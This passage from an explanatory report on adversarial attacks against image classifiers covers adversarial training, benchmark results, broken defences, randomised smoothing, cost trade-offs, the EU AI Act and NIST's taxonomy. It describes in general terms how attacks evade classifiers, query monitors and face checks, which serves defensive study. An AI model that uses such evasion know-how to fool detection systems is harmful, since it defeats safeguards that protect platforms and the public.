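Here θ is the list of weights, on which the loss J depends, and E is the average over all images and their labels.

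Suppose one set of weights gives a loss of 0.05 on a picture and 4.6 on its worst perturbed version. The model then assigns the right class a probability of 95 per cent before the attack and 1 per cent after it. Another set of weights gives losses of 0.22 and 0.69, or probabilities of 80 and 50 per cent. Ordinary training selects the first set and adversarial training the second, which gives the right class a lower probability on the original picture.

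In practice, the computer alternates between the two problems. It perturbs a batch of training images with PGD, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. Adjusting the weights changes which perturbations work, so the computer has to compute new ones for each batch. With the usual ten PGD steps, each training step takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, according to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Mądry and colleagues also found that a network has to be considerably larger to withstand strong attacks than to classify unaltered images.

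If the maximum in the formula were small for an image, no perturbation within the budget could fool the model on that image. But PGD finds a high loss, not necessarily the highest, so a better attack might still succeed. The training also does not guarantee robustness to changes outside the budget, such as a sticker, a rotation or heavy blur.

### Results on the public benchmark

In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues compare defended classifiers using one standard test. They attack each model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and count an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all four. The table shows the most robust models they offer for download, alongside ordinary ones. The last column gives the share of initially correct classifications that the attacks made wrong.

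| Test images and budget | Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps out of 255 | Adversarial | 93.68% | 73.71% | 21% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps | Ordinary | 94.78% | 0% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), 8 steps | Adversarial | 75.22% | 42.66% | 43% |
| ImageNet, 4 steps | Adversarial | 78.62% | 59.68% | 24% |
| ImageNet, 4 steps | Ordinary | 76.52% | 0% | 100% |

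In 2017 the best CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained had a robust accuracy of 46 per cent against their strongest attacks, so robustness has improved, but slowly. Bunzel (2026) notes in *VanillaBench* that the newest model in the benchmark dates from 2024, so progress may have moved outside it. On ImageNet, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports beating the previous record by 11.4 percentage points after training on a web-scale collection of images, and *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* reports a robust accuracy of 71.54 per cent. Neither model is among the downloadable ones, so the table probably understates what the largest training runs can achieve.

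The ImageNet rows compare a large recent network with a much older and smaller one, so they are not good evidence that a network can be made robust without losing accuracy. Bunzel compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. Where he could find an ordinary model of exactly the same design, the adversarially trained models were on average 4 to 14 points less accurate, depending on the test.

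The measured loss of accuracy depends on which score for the ordinary model is used as the reference. For one popular design, WideResNet-28-10, the most robust version in RobustBench's list classifies 92.16 per cent of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. The ordinary version scores 94.78 per cent in the same list and 96.0 per cent in the source that Bunzel used, so the loss is either 2.6 or 3.8 percentage points. Bunzel's complaint that papers on robustness rarely report any such reference is fair, because a buyer needs one to judge how much accuracy a robust model loses. The loss is consistent with the theorem that accuracy and robustness can conflict, though an average over existing models can't show that they must.

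Adversarial training may also reduce accuracy in bad weather. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 models on 1,000 images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary model classified 74.4 per cent correctly, while the three adversarially trained models classified between 22.0 and 38.8 per cent correctly. Fog is an unfavourable example, because adversarial training helps on average across many kinds of image damage, but fog matters to anyone running a roadside camera.

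More computing power alone is unlikely to close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues trained the top CIFAR-10 model in the table on 300 million synthetic images. They fitted curves to many training runs and predicted robust accuracy would level off near 90 per cent. They estimated that reaching human performance with existing methods would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. People also scored only about 90 per cent in their small study, because roughly one attacked image in ten no longer looked like its original class. The benchmark therefore counts some reasonable answers as errors.

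These results show how much adversarial training can protect general classifiers against an attacker who has white-box access and can change each pixel value only slightly. None of them comes from a content filter, a plate reader or a face check.

### Defences that failed when attackers adapted

Adversarial training stands out partly because so many other defences failed. Defensive distillation had seemed to work because it hid the gradient, and in 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that this was common. Of the nine defences they examined, all accepted at a leading machine-learning conference that year, seven relied on hidden gradients. New attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly.

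Eykholt and colleagues describe three ways a defence can hide the gradient. It can include a processing step that has no usable gradient, add randomness so that the gradient changes each time, or make the gradient vanish or explode. None of these removes the adversarial examples. An adaptive attacker, who studies the defence before designing the attack, can replace the processing step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, or average over many random draws, as Athalye and colleagues had done for printed objects.

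Researchers who knew about the problem still struggled to avoid it. In 2020 Florian Tramèr, Carlini and others defeated 13 published defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, although the inventors had tested most of them against adaptive attacks. In 2024 Carlini found that Sabre, a defence accepted at a major security conference, appeared robust because of a bug in its test code. Correcting one line reduced its robust accuracy to zero.

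The RobustBench team responded by restricting which defences it accepts. A defended model must have usable gradients, give the same answer each time it sees the same image, and not solve an optimisation problem while classifying. The team makes an exception for methods with a mathematical guarantee. It also invites outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, and aims to report the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found for each model.

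In 2026, two sources disagree on how robust MeanSparse is. Bunzel names it the most robust model on CIFAR-10, with 75.28 per cent under AutoAttack, but RobustBench's own list puts it second, with 73.10 per cent. RobustBench's scores for MeanSparse on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet are also 2.5 to 3.2 points lower. A stronger attack probably reduced the scores after the standard test. The difference is small compared with Sabre's collapse, but it changes which model ranks first.

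Eykholt and colleagues think that this history has made researchers too demanding of defences and too lenient with attacks. IBM, where some of the team work, has a software library with 31 defences against evasion. All of them either alter the model or filter its inputs, as though nothing else protected the system. As an example of leniency towards attacks, the team cite a published attack on software that looks for improper access to hospital records. The attacker, a doctor or nurse, needed to know about 30 per cent of a week's accesses, or nearly 25,000 requests. The team estimate that a doctor would see only about 140.

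Few real systems give an attacker the unlimited access that some tests assume, but an ad blocker does, as does any other model that runs on the attacker's own device. A weak test is a poor substitute, because an operator who relies on hidden gradients for protection may not learn of the weakness until somebody exploits it.

### Randomised smoothing and its guarantee

Randomised smoothing offers a guarantee that no later attack can break. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter set out the standard version in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The system makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the majority answer. If a share p of all possible noisy copies gets that answer, and p is more than half, no perturbation shorter than a certain length can change the majority:

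radius = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

The length is Euclidean, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. For p = 0.9 it is about 1.28, so with σ = 0.25 the radius is

0.25 × 1.28 ≈ 0.32

The guarantee works because a perturbation of length r shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by r/σ standard deviations, so a short one hardly changes it. In the worst case, the share of copies that still get the original answer falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). A perturbation of length 0.2 could reduce the share from 90 to about 68 per cent, which is still a majority. At length 0.32 the share could fall to one half, and the guarantee ends.

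This radius is very small compared with the usual budget per pixel value. Changing all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image by 8 steps out of 255 gives a perturbation of length

√150,528 × 8/255 ≈ 12.2

which is 38 times the radius. A perturbation within the radius could change about 6,700 of the values by a single step, or about 100 of them by 8 steps. The guarantee thus covers almost none of the perturbations that Zhang and colleagues used on commercial filters. That doesn't prove that their perturbations would fool a smoothed model, only that nobody could rule it out in advance.

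Using more copies doesn't help much. The operator has to estimate p from a sample, and even if the classifier gave the same answer for 100,000 noisy copies, the operator could claim a radius of only about 0.95 with 99.9 per cent confidence. Stronger noise extends the radius but makes images harder to classify. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues guaranteed correct answers for 49 per cent of images against perturbations shorter than 0.5.

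Smoothing also takes more computation, roughly 1,000 times as much for a filter that classifies 1,000 copies of each upload. It guarantees only that the answer will stay the same, so if the model misses a banned picture without any attack, smoothing can guarantee that it will also miss slightly altered versions.

### When a robust model pays for itself

Raff and colleagues, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, ask how much accuracy a company should be willing to give up. Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary model and z the accuracy lost by making it robust. A share q of inputs are attacks. An ordinary error costs cₙ and a successful attack costs cₐ. The two models cost the same when

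cₙ(1 − q)(1 − A) + cₐq = cₙ(1 − q)(1 − A + z) + cₐq(1 − A + z)

The left side is the ordinary model, which makes its usual errors on honest inputs and fails on every attack. On the right, the robust model makes slightly more errors but makes them at the same rate on both kinds of input. Solving for z gives the largest loss of accuracy worth accepting:

z = cₐqA / (cₙ(1 − q) + cₐq)

(The simplified equation printed in the paper leaves out a factor of z, but this result follows from the full one.)

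An ordinary model might be 95 per cent accurate and face attacks on 1 per cent of its inputs. If a successful attack counts the same as an ordinary error, z is 0.95 points, so the robust model must be at least 94.05 per cent accurate. If a successful attack counts 50 times as much, z rises to about 32 points, and an accuracy of about 63 per cent is enough. The table shows the results for 10,000 inputs.

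| | Ordinary model, 95% accurate | Robust model, 94.05% | Robust model, 63.12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on 9,900 honest inputs | 495 | 589 | 3,651 |
| Errors on 100 attacks | 100 | 6 | 37 |
| Total cost, equal costs | 595 | 595 | 3,688 |
| Total cost, attacks 50 times as costly | 5,495 | 887 | 5,495 |

In the last column, the operator breaks even but mishandles more than 3,000 additional honest inputs. In a content filter or a benefits check, many of those errors would affect people who did nothing wrong, and the operator might not count all the harm to them.

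The result depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that every attack beats the ordinary model, which is far too pessimistic for many attackers. Simple colour changes usually failed against commercial filters, and the review itself cites a success rate of 33 per cent or lower for attackers with imperfect knowledge. The second is that attacks don't raise the robust model's error rate. The benchmark contradicts this, since the best CIFAR-10 model gets 6 per cent of ordinary images wrong but 26 per cent of attacked ones. (The text of the paper goes further and states that attacks on the robust model always fail, but the equation gives them the ordinary error rate.)

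The benchmark's figures can replace both. If 1 per cent of inputs are again attacks, then among 10,000 inputs the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model makes about 109 more errors on unattacked images than the ordinary model in the earlier table, and stops about 74 attacks. It is therefore worth using if a successful attack does at least 1.5 times as much harm as an ordinary error. If only a third of attacks would have beaten the ordinary model, and the robust model classifies those attacks as accurately as ordinary images, the ratio rises to about 4.

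The choice of ordinary model matters even more. The most accurate one in Bunzel's comparison gets 99.5 per cent of CIFAR-10 images right. The robust model makes about 576 more errors than that one on unaltered images, and even if every attack worked, a successful attack would have to do nearly 8 times as much harm as an ordinary error to justify using the robust model.

None of these figures includes the cost of training. Raff and colleagues estimate the extra computation at 100 to more than 1,000 times that of an ordinary model, far above the factor of nine per training step that Bartoldson and colleagues give. Larger networks and more training images could explain some of the difference. Raff and colleagues advise most companies against robust models, which is reasonable where attacks are rare and cost the company little. They make exceptions for models that attackers can extract from a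 product or have already stolen. Their model does not support a general rule, because the answer depends on q and cₐ, and few operators know either value.

### Measures outside the model

An operator can also make attacks harder to prepare or easier to discover, as Facebook does with its layered spam defences. Alecci and colleagues recommend layered defences for image moderation too, though they tested each service alone. The evidence is stronger for some measures than for others, and each has drawbacks for honest users.

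Attacks that estimate a gradient from a model's answers needed thousands to millions of queries per image in the laboratory, so a limit of a few dozen would stop the published versions. Monitoring for many similar queries is more targeted, but attackers can adapt to it. In 2023 Ryan Feng and others adjusted known attacks to avoid detection by several such monitors, raising the attacks' success rate from almost zero to almost 100 per cent. Neither measure stops an attacker who computes the perturbation on a public model, because the attack may then need only one upload.

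Limits also affect people who have done nothing wrong. Suppose a benefits office locks an account after three failed face checks, and an honest applicant fails each check 10 per cent of the time. If the failures were independent, one in every 1,000 honest applicants would be locked out. The real rate would be higher, because somebody with an old phone or poor lighting is likely to fail repeatedly. Raff and colleagues suggest other barriers, such as requiring a credit card to sign up, which would exclude people who don't have one.

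In the study of Chinese sexual advertising, the four detectors together caught 64 per cent of the images found, compared with 40 per cent for the best one alone. But those advertisers apparently used simple tricks. Attackers who target a combination can do better, as they did against five hashes at once and, in the phishing contest, against seven detectors. False alarms also add up. If each of four detectors independently flags 1 per cent of innocent pictures, and any one of them can block a picture, the system blocks almost 4 per cent of innocent pictures. Requiring two detectors to agree would reduce false alarms but make evasion easier.

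**Random human audits.** Raff and colleagues recommend that people check a random sample of decisions, which limits how common undetected attacks can be. They argue for this but did not test it in a trial, though the statistics are sound. If reviewers check 1,000 randomly chosen pictures that a filter passed and find no violations, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 0.3 per cent. On a platform that passes 10 million pictures a day, that could still mean up to 30,000 missed violations a day.

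An audit works equally well against blur, perturbations and tricks nobody has thought of, provided a person can recognise the content. It can't help if a roadside camera never saved a picture. It also means that strangers look at the private pictures of people who aren't under suspicion, and these reviewers may see distressing material.

A retrained model may not share the old one's weaknesses. Raff and colleagues suggest that even quarterly retraining would limit how long an attack stays useful. In Nakkiran's experiment, though, standard perturbations computed on one network still fooled a newly trained one about half the time, so retraining alone may leave many of them working.

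Training on known attacks helps more, but it may also make the model flag more harmless images. After Li, Ma and colleagues trained a model on disguised messages, it flagged about five times as many harmless images as before. An operator who retrains every few months needs to measure the change in false flags each time.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is unusual among laws in naming adversarial examples. Article 15 requires "high-risk" AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. They must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks, including "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

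That wording covers simple obfuscation as well as optimised perturbations, since it depends on the purpose of the input and not on how it was made. It fits injection attacks less well, because the face matcher may make no mistake, but the general duty to resist the exploitation of vulnerabilities should cover them.

These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on an amending law, known as the digital omnibus, that moves this date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, the omnibus moves the date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

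Many of the enforcement systems discussed in earlier sections are not on the list:

| System | Does Article 15 apply? |
|---|---|
| Face recognition that picks people out at a distance | Yes, where the Act permits its use at all |
| Check that a selfie matches a person's own identity document | Generally no, because the list excludes systems that only verify a claimed identity |
| Software with which a public authority assesses eligibility for benefits | Generally yes |
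| Model that reads medical scans | Usually yes, if it is a medical device that needs outside assessment |
| Content filter on a social network | Not listed |
| Plate reader for tolls or fines | Not listed as such |

The exclusion of identity verification leaves a large gap here. Face checks like those that fraudsters passed in Shanghai and California would mostly fall outside Article 15 if a European authority used them only to confirm someone's identity. The software that then decided whether the person qualified for a benefit could fall inside it. Plate readers are a less certain case, since a system that also profiles drivers for a criminal investigation might come under the Act's separate entry for law enforcement.

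Even for listed systems, the Act sets no perturbation budget, minimum robust accuracy or required test. Measures must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", wording that supports a calculation like that of Raff and colleagues but doesn't specify whose costs to count. A provider could argue for adversarial training, or for an ordinary model with query limits and monitoring. The Act leaves some of this detail to technical standards, and a provider who follows the official ones is presumed to comply.

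The Act also limits how far a provider can sacrifice accuracy for robustness, because Article 15 requires an appropriate level of both. Providers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions for use, so a buyer should be able to see how accurate a robust model is, though not necessarily how much more accurate an ordinary one would have been. To guard against false alarms, Article 14 requires at least two people to separately confirm a match from a remote face-recognition system before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities.

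### NIST's taxonomy

NIST's 2025 taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, gives developers, buyers and regulators a common vocabulary but imposes no duties. It is intended partly to inform later standards. For AI systems that classify or predict, it divides attacks into evasion, poisoning (tampering with training data or the model) and privacy attacks, which extract information about the data or the model. It describes each by the stage at which it happens and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Attacks on generative models, such as hiding instructions in material that a chatbot reads, have their own categories.

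The taxonomy discusses adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification as defences against evasion. Formal verification tries to prove mathematically that no perturbation within a budget can change a model's answer. The taxonomy warns that all three defences reduce accuracy or require more computation, and it doesn't recommend one for a particular use or define an acceptable success rate for attacks. An agency buying a plate reader could use the taxonomy's terms to ask a supplier which attacks it had tested, what access the attacker had and what the perturbation budget was. The agency would still have to decide how many missed plates and how many wrongly accused drivers it would accept.
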